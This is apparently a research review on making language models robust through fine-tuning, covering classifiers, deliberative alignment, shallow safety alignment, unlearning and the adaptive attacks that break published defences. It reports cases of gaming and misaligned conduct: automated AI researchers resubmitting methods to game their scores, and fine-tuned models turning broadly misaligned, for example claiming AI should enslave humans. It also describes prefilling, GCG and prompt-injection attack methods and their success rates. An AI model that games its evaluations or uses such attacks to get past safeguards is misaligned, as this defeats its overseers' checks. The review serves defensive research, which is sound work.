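An outside group can't add a probe to Claude because it can't read Claude's activations. It also lacks Anthropic's record of attacks, which included about 7,000 exchanges used to test the probe, and it can't check a filter on a month of real traffic. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their method for security reasons. A university could therefore build a similar filter but couldn't show that it works as well in a product.

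Much of the rest is ordinary fine-tuning, though, which supports the case for academic work. The filter is a fine-tuned language model, and a university group can train one from open weights. The group can write its own rules, generate examples with an open-weight model, and test the filter on published jailbreaks. A filter that reads only text can protect a closed model as well as an open one, if the service's operator installs it.

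Probes need even less compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter filter. Zou and colleagues had already built a probe for Mistral-7B in 2024.

Private usage data also mattered less than one might expect, because both Anthropic teams needed it mainly to check how often their finished filters refused ordinary users. Sharma and colleagues got their harmless training examples from contractors rather than from customers' conversations. Both teams set their filters' thresholds partly with WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

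Anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch off its filters, so open filters are mainly useful to a company or hospital that offers an open model to others and wants to control what they can do with it.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's deliberative alignment changes the model itself. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues described it in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), a paper about the company's o-series reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The method teaches a model the text of the rules and how to reason about them, whereas ordinary safety training leaves the model to infer the rules from examples of good behaviour.

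First, a reasoning model receives a request and the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy. The model reasons about how the policy applies, then answers. A second model, which can also read the policy, scores the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the first model on the reasoning and answers, so the model has to learn to recall the policy itself. Then, during reinforcement learning, the model answers new requests, and a judge with access to the policy rewards good answers.

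Suppose a user asks in a simple cipher how to launder money. A model with this training can decode the request, recall the policy against helping with financial crime, and refuse, even if none of its training examples used that cipher. Guan and colleagues reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. Some of the difference may have come from o1's reasoning ability, which GPT-4o lacked.

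An outside group could follow the same steps with an open-weight reasoning model, its own policy and another open model as judge. The first stage is fine-tuning on text the model wrote itself, and a service such as Tinker can handle small-scale reinforcement learning. But the group couldn't start from OpenAI's unreleased model, repeat its reinforcement learning at full scale, or read o1's full reasoning, which OpenAI hides from users. If the method works much better on stronger reasoning models, a small experiment could understate its usefulness.

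### Who does the research

Zico Kolter has posts in both academia, at Carnegie Mellon, and industry, at OpenAI and Gray Swan. When an interviewer asked him in February 2025 whether AI companies would do Gray Swan's work themselves, Kolter (2025) replied in *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter* that the big labs would want to build safety and reliability into their products in house, because it was a core technology.

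Kolter expected frontier labs to buy Gray Swan's testing tools. He expected to sell robust models and filters to other businesses, such as a company that doesn't want its customer service bot to write code. This fits the view that outsiders are most useful for finding failures, but Kolter was describing who would pay for a product, and a lab that wouldn't buy a defence might still use one from a published paper.

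The gap in resources helps explain this division of work. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, examined 650 notable models. In the early 2010s academic labs built about 65% of the models that used the most computation for their time, but by the early 2020s they built about 10%. The AI Index figures for 2025 show that industry has kept its lead.

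Academics increasingly study models that companies have released. By 2021, around 3% of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, examined Google's language model BERT or ran experiments on it. Besiroglu and colleagues think academics are well suited to scrutinising industry's models because they are independent and freer to publish unfavourable findings, but expect them to do less of this as the largest models become harder to access and study. They therefore recommend that public computing programmes favour work on safety, security and understanding how models work.

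In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, 795 from six American universities and 383 from five companies. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the universities. The companies' most cited work was on testing models and on alignment, which includes most post-training.

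These figures measure whose research gets cited, which is different from whose research makes models more robust. A company's paper may attract citations because it describes a famous product. The study also leaves out universities outside the United States and non-profits such as EleutherAI, which led the work on filtering pretraining data.

Strauss and colleagues are more persuasive about access to data. Companies can see how millions of people use their models and which safeguards fail and how, while outsiders mostly have old chat logs and incidents reported in the press. Companies publish little about this. Only about 4% of their research on generative AI covered subjects such as misinformation, persuasion or use in medicine and finance, compared with 6% of universities' research.

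Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering. They probably missed some, since *Constitutional Classifiers* appeared two months before their cut-off and isn't among the four. But if filters are as important as Anthropic's results suggest, outsiders have had very little published work to build on.

### Automated researchers and 28 human ones

Developers may also gain an advantage by automating post-training research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this with Claude Opus 4.8 in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). The work came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, with one author at Berkeley. The researchers chose ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each, five copies of Claude worked in parallel on an open-weight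 model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

Each copy read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

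It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The copies could see one another's results and kept trying new methods for up to 48 hours. They couldn't train on a stronger model's answers or on the benchmarks themselves.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that Claude had never seen. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

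For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic's summary, the automated researchers achieved 85% of the possible improvement on deception and the humans achieved 20%.

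The contest was very uneven, however. The humans submitted a written idea and never saw how it performed, while Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Taking the best of so many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. The scoring also put untested ideas at a severe disadvantage, because an idea that greatly improved three benchmarks but slightly worsened a fourth got zero. A human researcher would normally see that result and fix the problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say that this isn't a direct comparison.

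The team also gave 30 automated runs a human idea to start from, and these did about as well as 30 runs without one. This is better evidence that Claude didn't need a person to suggest a direction, because both groups could iterate. It is weaker evidence about the value of human research in general, because Claude had read the same human-written papers in both groups. In a test on sycophancy, removing the survey of earlier research reduced the improvement from 29.4% to 20.7%, though the team ran each version only once.

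Claude's methods drew heavily on published work. Nearly all its methods for reducing power-seeking used preference training, mostly DPO, which Stanford researchers introduced. Its jailbreak defences combined safety fine-tuning with a published technique for editing the direction in a model's activations that controls refusal. The benchmarks also came from earlier papers, many by academics, and without them Claude would have had no scores to improve. If automated researchers become common, designing good tests may become a more valuable academic contribution than proposing another training method.

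For jailbreaks, prompt injection and three other failures, the best method also lowered the model's score for following instructions by 9.5 to 12 points. These methods still passed the capability check, which could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The check didn't measure needless refusals. If a robustness gain has to leave the model about as useful as before, some of these results may not count as gains.

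Nothing in the main experiment required a frontier developer's resources. The team published its code, and each copy of Claude cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five copies for 48 hours would cost $960 plus the cost of GPUs. A university group could use the same system to search for defences on open-weight models. It would need to watch for cheating, which the team found in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating consisted of resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

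A smaller experiment did need Anthropic's access. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some safety training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. Sonnet 5 made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours, and its best dataset had only about 2,400 examples. The model trained on that dataset scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version.

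This supports the view that a small amount of fine-tuning can considerably change a frontier model's behaviour. But Sonnet 5 had spent those 60 hours improving its model's score on this same audit, which may favour that model over the released one. The team also didn't check whether the improvements would persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. An academic group could easily write 2,400 examples, but it would need Anthropic to let it train and test an unfinished version of Claude.

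## What fine-tuning changes inside a model

If a university group fine-tunes a model and it stops explaining how to break into a house, the training may have changed the model in any of three ways. It may have erased information about locks and alarms, made the model less likely to help with crime of any kind, or only made an apology the most likely reply to questions about burglary. All three models would get the same score on a test of ordinary requests, but the third would be much easier to attack.

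People who want to make models robust during pretraining suspect that fine-tuning mainly changes which of its existing behaviours a model shows, and leaves its knowledge and aims roughly as they were after pretraining. "Aims" here means only tendencies that appear across many situations, such as honesty or a willingness to deceive. The evidence for this claim is strong for knowledge, fairly strong for refusals, and mixed for aims.

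### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the claim its best-known form, the superficial alignment hypothesis. In this view, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment (the paper's term for the training that follows) teaches it which formats to use when talking to people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

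"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested this by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, with no reinforcement learning. Human judges rated the resulting model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of 300 test prompts, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, on 65%. The model also beat the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from another dataset.

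The safety results were weaker. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples dealt with harmful or offensive requests. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including only six of the ten with malicious intent. With so few safety examples, this result doesn't show how the model would have behaved if it had been trained on a thousand of them.

*LIMA* shows that a little fine-tuning can be enough to get good answers, but this doesn't rule out deeper changes from more fine-tuning. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly objects that such studies don't show how much of alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) adds that the superficial alignment hypothesis never defines "knowledge" or "capabilities". Supporters of the hypothesis variously cite how few examples a model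 needs, how few parameters have to change, and how much a good prompt can do without training. These are different properties, so a critic can refute one version of the hypothesis without refuting the others.

### Abilities and facts that remain

Nobody has a full list of what a model trained on the web can do, which makes it hard to check whether fine-tuning has deleted anything. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by training small models on artificial tasks. One model learned to count how often certain letters, mostly "a", appeared in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count "b", using strings in which "b" always appeared one more time than "a". The model could therefore get the right answer by counting "a" as before and adding one.

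When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned a model with a low learning rate, which keeps each change to the weights small, removing 5 to 15 neurons afterward brought back much of its ability to count "a". The old ability seems to have remained underneath a small, local change, which they call a wrapper.

They found something similar in small models that write children's stories. After they fine-tuned one model to avoid plot twists, 12% of its stories contained a twist, the same share as a model that had seen no twists in pretraining. They then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, the share was 56% for the first model and 31% for the second, so the first had kept some of what it had learned about twists in pretraining.

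The size of the change depended on the learning rate. The fine-tuning experiments used rates 10 or 100 times lower than in pretraining, and the higher of the two rates sometimes altered the underlying computation. Fine-tuning may therefore appear to make only shallow changes partly because people usually do it at low learning rates.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ran a stricter test on Llama-3-8B. When a model quickly relearns a fact after unlearning, it is hard to tell whether the model remembered the fact or learned it afresh. They therefore used unrelated facts, such as the years of different historical events, so that learning some would not help the model guess the others. They made the model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them, and asked about the rest. If the model answered more of these questions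 correctly than it would by guessing, the information must still have been in the weights.

Researchers tried three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with training to preserve other knowledge, and training on wrong answers. The methods mostly hid facts from pretraining rather than removing them. Retraining brought accuracy on those facts back to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining. The questions had four options, so lucky guesses account for part of that figure. But retraining often recovered the facts even when the unlearning was strong enough to ruin the model's other knowledge.

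Facts that the model learned in fine-tuning were easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Deeb and Roger taught the model the birth years of invented people, then made it unlearn them. With two of the three methods, accuracy after retraining was less than 35% of the original model's, close to what guessing would give. They tried this with only one dataset, but it suggests that a method that removes facts learned in fine-tuning may only hide facts learned in pretraining. Academics could miss this because they often test unlearning on invented facts, which they can control.

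Ordinary question-and-answer tests wouldn't reveal the difference. But according to *K-Bench* (2026), unlearning methods that change the weights are based on the assumption that such tests adequately show what knowledge remains.

### Refusals in the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the same requests. Starting the base model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut that rate to 2%. The model had already learned in pretraining how a sentence with that opening usually continues, so safety training could prevent most harmful answers by changing little except the opening.

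To check whether it had, they took harmful answers written by another model and compared the safety-trained and base models' predictions at every token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At position k it is

D_k = Σ_v p_safe(v) · log( p_safe(v) / p_base(v) )

where v runs over every possible next token, and p_safe(v) and p_base(v) are the probabilities the two models give it after the same request and the same first k − 1 tokens of the answer. It is zero when the models predict the same thing. For both model families they tested, the divergence was much larger in the first few tokens than later. They call this shallow safety alignment.

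An invented example shows why this matters. A simple model of harm is

chance of harm = chance of a compliant opening × chance of a harmful continuation after it

| | Compliant opening | Harmful continuation | Measured harm | Harm if the attacker writes the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 90% | 72% | 90% |
| After shallow training | 1% | 90% | 0.9% | 90% |
| After deeper training | 18% | 5% | 0.9% | 5% |

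Shallow training reduces measured harm from 72% to 0.9% without changing the model's tendency to continue a harmful answer once it has started. The deeper training in the last row scores the same on ordinary requests, but it is the only training that protects against prefilling. Real models are less extreme, and prefilling a harmful answer on Llama-2-7B-Chat worked 42% of the time with five tokens and 57% with 40.

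Qi and colleagues think ordinary training data leads to this shortcut, because people who write example answers don't start giving a bomb recipe and then refuse to finish it. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful answer for the training to penalise.

To supply the missing examples, they took 256 harmful requests with harmful answers, cut each answer off after up to 100 tokens, and trained the model to refuse from that point. In half the cases, they left out the partial answer and trained the model to refuse from the start. They also included harmless requests with the original model's answers, to preserve its usual behaviour.

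| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varying the sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

As intended, the model's predictions now differed more from the base model's in the later parts of harmful answers. So the shallowness came largely from the training data, and a university group could reduce it with a few hundred examples. The model's win rate in a general test of answer quality fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. But the GCG attack still worked nearly a fifth of the time, and fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the protection.

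Later work also found that depth depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer. A staged form of preference training suppressed it 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, on average across three models.

Models also seem to detect harm well after the opening of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and reading the model's activations at that marker. Those activations distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly the longer the answer had run, and much better than activations at the answer's own last token. The information needed to stop is therefore available even when the model keeps writing.

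Qi and colleagues also tested whether protecting the opening would protect refusals during later fine-tuning. Their training loss reduces the learning signal at each token as the model moves away from its original predictions. The signal's weight at token t is

w_t = 2σ( β_t · [log p_original(y_t) − log p_new(y_t)] )

where y_t is the token in the training data, σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β_t sets how strictly the loss holds the model to its original prediction. The weight starts at 1. If training makes a token ten times as likely as before, the weight falls to about 0.02 at the strictest setting (β = 2), which they used for the second to fifth tokens. It falls only to 0.89 at the setting they used after the fifth token (β = 0.1).

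After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 89% of harmful requests under the usual loss and 5% under a loss that limited how much the first five tokens of an answer could change. The second loss barely constrained later tokens, and these tests used ordinary requests, so the model may still have become more willing to continue a harmful answer. Only a company that sells fine-tuning could enforce this loss.

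### Why a model might spring back

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes elasticity, a model's tendency to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, as a general reason why fine-tuning should be easy to undo. The paper treats a language model as a program for compressing text. An ideal compressor needs −log₂ p bits to store a token that the model predicted with probability p, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Training a model to predict better is therefore the same as training it to compress better.

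A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so it does best by favouring whatever makes up most of its data. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data, and D₃ a still smaller dataset that someone adds later. Ji and colleagues derive that, as D₃ grows,

rate of loss on D₂ ≈ (|D₁| / |D₂|) × rate of loss on D₁

up to a constant factor, where |D| is the size of a dataset. For Kimi K2 and a safety dataset of 50 million tokens, the ratio is 310,000. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak one much further than the stiff one.

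That number isn't a forecast, because the proof assumes that a few responses account for much of each dataset and treats all the data as one pool that the model compresses together. Real training is sequential, and the last few hundred examples can matter far more than they would in the pool. If the argument is roughly right, though, the effect of safety material should last longer when there is more of it, which favours putting it into pretraining.

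In their main experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The initial drop was also steeper in models with more pretraining and in larger models, across sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

Training on unsafe examples directly teaches unsafe behaviour, so a fast drop in safety doesn't by itself show that a model is returning to its pretrained state. The levelling off that followed is somewhat better evidence, and Ji and colleagues attribute it to the model having come close to that state. They also found that a partly fine-tuned model reached a lower loss when trained to imitate an earlier version of itself than when trained to imitate a later one. This held in every comparison, but some differences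 were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721), and the loss may be lower simply because earlier versions write more predictable text.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can change how it answers unrelated questions. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, for example claiming that AI should enslave humans or offering harmful advice. The original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1.

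Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The same training on secure code didn't cause it, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested, for instance to teach a class. The requested code was just as insecure, so they suggest that the effect depends on the intent the assistant appears to have.

Fine-tuning also changed refusals and general conduct separately. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, but models trained to comply with such requests didn't become broadly misaligned. Someone who measures only refusals could therefore miss a large change in a model's behavior.

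The effect depends on details of training and testing, though. Misaligned answers were more common when the test questions resembled the format of the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to fix misaligned models almost at once, but that the lengths of the training answers explained most of this. When the lengths were evened out, models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and recovery. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points to evidence that scores shift substantially when a different judge marks the same answers, and that the usual score doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. But it also notes that other researchers have produced the effect in several model families, even with rank-1 LoRA, the smallest possible correction to a weight matrix.

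Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to the erosion of earlier safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also produced it in a base model, which had no safety training. But the base model answered everything in code, so they had to put their questions inside a web program, where an insecure answer and a misaligned one can be hard to tell apart.

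*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that narrow training activates a persona, a consistent way of behaving, that the model already had. It cites work showing that separately trained models end up with nearly the same direction in their activations. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning could be used to predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards, which also suggests that the training builds on something already in the model.

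If this explanation is right, emergent misalignment is compatible with part of the shallow view, because fine-tuning can change a model's behavior across many subjects while only selecting among characters the model learned to imitate in pretraining. A well-behaved character might then be as easy to select as a misaligned one. That would help academics, but the next person to fine-tune the model could just as easily select a different character.

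### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

A similar dispute concerns reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after this training using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

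pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, and training raises this to 80%. Given 256 attempts, the base model already had a 99.4% chance of solving the problem at least once, so training made an existing ability more reliable. The paper concludes that the trained models' lines of reasoning all existed in the base models, and that the trained models could no longer find some solutions that the base models could.

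*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports an exception. Its method finds problems that a model rarely or never solves, gives the model guidance from a teacher, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new reasoning reliable. Scores rose for base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, whether they had one attempt at each problem or 256. Because the new reasoning came from the teacher, this shows that post-training can extend what a model can do, but not that reinforcement learning alone can. Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, since it might succeed once in 10,000 attempts.

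Making a good response reliable may be enough for robustness, because users see the first answer. But an attacker who can keep trying may need only one failure.

### Refusal, style, knowledge, skill and disposition

Fine-tuning can make a model refuse far more often, and Qi and colleagues' recovery examples show that it can affect more than the opening words of a response. Nobody has shown that such refusals withstand an attacker who can retrain the model freely.

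Style is the easiest thing for fine-tuning to change. The *LIMA* model could hold a conversation after training only on single questions and answers, and adding 30 example dialogues to its training made its conversations much better.

Fine-tuning can add knowledge. In one experiment, Deeb and Roger trained a model until it answered 98% of questions about invented birth years correctly. Removing knowledge that a model learned in pretraining is much harder, and the three methods they tested mostly hid that knowledge. There is better evidence for data filtering as a way to keep a model from knowing how to modify a virus.

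Fine-tuning mostly makes a model's existing skills more reliable or less visible, though training with a teacher model can add new ones. Adjusting existing skills is enough for some defences, such as Meta-SecAlign's defence against prompt injection. A shallow change can protect an honest user as long as it works against new attacks and nobody removes it with further training.

The shallow view is weakest on general disposition, since training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad code changed its behaviour on unrelated subjects. Training data that looks harmless can also have broad effects. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training on number sequences written by a misaligned model can cause misalignment, even when numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, are removed. There is less evidence that fine-tuning can produce broad improvement,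 though the small dataset that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote for an early Claude Opus 4.8 is a promising case.

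## Whether measured gains hold under stronger tests and in larger models

How much protection fine-tuning gives a model depends on who is attacking it. The people who build a defence are usually the first to test it, and they usually use a model far smaller than a frontier one. When others attack the same defence harder, most of the measured gain tends to disappear. Whether gains hold in larger models is less clear, because few people have tested these defences on them.

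### Why published figures fall

Many papers test a defence with a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models. A real attacker who fails will try something else, so an adaptive test lets the attacker study the defence and revise the attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used both kinds of test on several defences for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. On average, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8%.

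Some researchers search for new attacks, but not very hard, because searching takes a lot of compute. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, note that GCG normally queries the model 512 times at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 times, to produce one short attack. A group with a few GPUs may stop much earlier, or run a standard attack without adapting it to the defence.

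A defence can also overfit to the attacks in its training data. For example, models trained with SecAlign learned to ignore whatever instruction came last.

Automated judges add errors in both directions. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 model replies. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. Three general chat models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. The rate a judge reports is

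reported rate = true rate × recall / precision

where recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and precision is the share of flagged replies that really are harmful. If half the replies are harmful, the classifier would report an attack success rate of 58%. A chat model with a recall of 6% and a precision of 90% would report 3%. Changing the judge could therefore look like an enormous gain in robustness.

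False alarms also build up when an attacker gets many tries and one flagged reply counts as a success, so a retest that ignores them can exaggerate a defence's failure. When *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrected for false alarms in one comparison, the attack that had looked strongest became the weakest.

Research on image classifiers went through a similar cycle about a decade ago. Tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers published many defences, which others regularly broke with variants of simple, known attacks. In 2017, for example, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting doctored images. According to Nasr and colleagues, adversarial training gave meaningful protection only when it searched for new attacks throughout training, and then only against the kinds of attack it had searched for.

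### Twelve defences under stronger attack

Nasr and colleagues, who came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The team chose the approach that seemed most likely to work against each defence, and checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure the judge hadn't wrongly counted them as successes.

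Three of the 12 defences used fine-tuning. Attack success against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96% with the team's attacks. Circuit breaking, which had reduced average attack success to between 4% and 10% in its original tests, failed on every request in a standard harmful set. StruQ failed in every case the team tried. Defences that relied on filters or extra instructions in the prompt did little better, so the problem is not specific to fine-tuning. The rates aren't comparable between defences, because the team mostly tested each one on the benchmark from its original paper.

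Other retests had similar results. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Schwinn and Geisler had already broken both released circuit-breaking models 100% of the time after making three changes to an attack from the original evaluation. That attack requires the model's weights. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues tested eight prompt injection defences and that adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each.

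*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups designed to keep a model from revealing secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When software checked the answers before users saw them, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks, but a program can recognise a known secret much more easily than a harmful action.

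*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak defences, takes a more favourable view. It calls fine-tuning a "fundamental and durable form of robustness" on the grounds that a fine-tuned model can resist a wide range of attacks without outside help. The retests suggest that this protection often doesn't last once attackers adapt.

However, Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. A defence that makes attacks require a hundred times more computing power can therefore get the same score as one that does nothing. The researchers argue that a defence is not secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. That standard is sensible for an agent with access to a bank account, but may be too strict for a homework assistant.

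### Training against stronger attacks

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues at Berkeley (2026) tried to fix Meta-SecAlign's weakness with more fine-tuning. Sizhe Chen, the lead author, had also led SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign.

The first of two changes was to train on much stronger attacks. For each example, an attacker model keeps rewriting the planted instruction, and a judge scores how far the model being trained follows each version. After 240 attempts, that model trains on the most successful one.

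The second was to change the loss. Meta-SecAlign's preference training compares the new model with the original one on the same input, planted instruction included. This keeps the new model close to one that obeys planted instructions. SecPO compares it with how the original model responds to the clean input:

L = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y_good | x_inj) / π₀(y_good | x_clean)) − log(π(y_bad | x_inj) / π₀(y_bad | x_clean)) ] )

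Here x_inj is the input with the planted instruction and x_clean is the same input without it. The other symbols mean the same as in SecAlign's loss.

The new loss concentrates training on the examples where the planted instruction shifted the original model most towards the bad answer. Every example starts with a weight of 0.5 under the old loss, but with σ(βΔ) under the new one, where Δ measures that shift. If β is 0.1, an example with a Δ of 20 starts at 0.88, while one where the instruction had no effect still starts at 0.5.

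The table shows attack success on AgentDojo for three versions of Qwen3.6-27B.

| Version | Fixed attacks | Up to 800 adaptive attempts per case |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 26.9% | 81.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2.2% | 78.8% |
| SecPO with stronger training attacks | 0.0% | 8.8% |

The attacker succeeded in 65, 63 and 7 of the 80 cases in the adaptive test. Meta-SecAlign stopped nearly all the fixed attacks but gave almost no protection against a persistent attacker. The SecPO model's GPQA Diamond score fell only from 81.3% to 80.8%, and it completed slightly more ordinary AgentDojo tasks than the original model.

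This is the best evidence so far that gains from academic fine-tuning can hold up under a strong test. The attacks used for testing also differed from those used in training. But the defence's own developers ran the test, and Meta-SecAlign's developers had also tested it themselves before outsiders broke it. With only 80 cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be between about 4% and 17%. The team also switched off the model's reasoning.

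Some university groups have enough compute for this kind of training. Searching for attacks while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs. The team then reused those attacks to train Qwen3.6-27B in seven hours on eight H200s, and published them so that other groups can skip the search.

### What happens over many attempts

The pass@k formula applies to attackers as well as to models solving problems. If each independent attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

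| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If a defence lowers a jailbreak's success rate per attempt from 10% to 1%, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. That will stop most people who copy a jailbreak from a forum and give up after one or two tries, but it will barely slow down someone with a script and a few hours to run it.

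Models that resist most attacks can still fail when many people keep trying, as a public competition showed in March and April 2025. Gray Swan AI ran it with the UK AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attack attempts on 22 models. Only about 3.4% succeeded, but every model eventually failed on every kind of behaviour tested. When the organisers replayed a selection of the successful attacks, a single attempt produced 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts produced nearly all of them on most models.

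*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Participants had to make an agent do something harmful without revealing this in its answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The open-weight models, including Meta's SecAlign-70B, were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so attackers did not run out of attacks that worked.

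Real attempts aren't independent, though. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario if participants spread them evenly. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, attackers should have succeeded in about 80% of the scenarios, but they succeeded in only 13 (35%). Some scenarios were evidently much harder than others, and in those, a calculation that gives every attempt the same chance overstates the danger. It can also understate the danger, because attackers learn from their failures.

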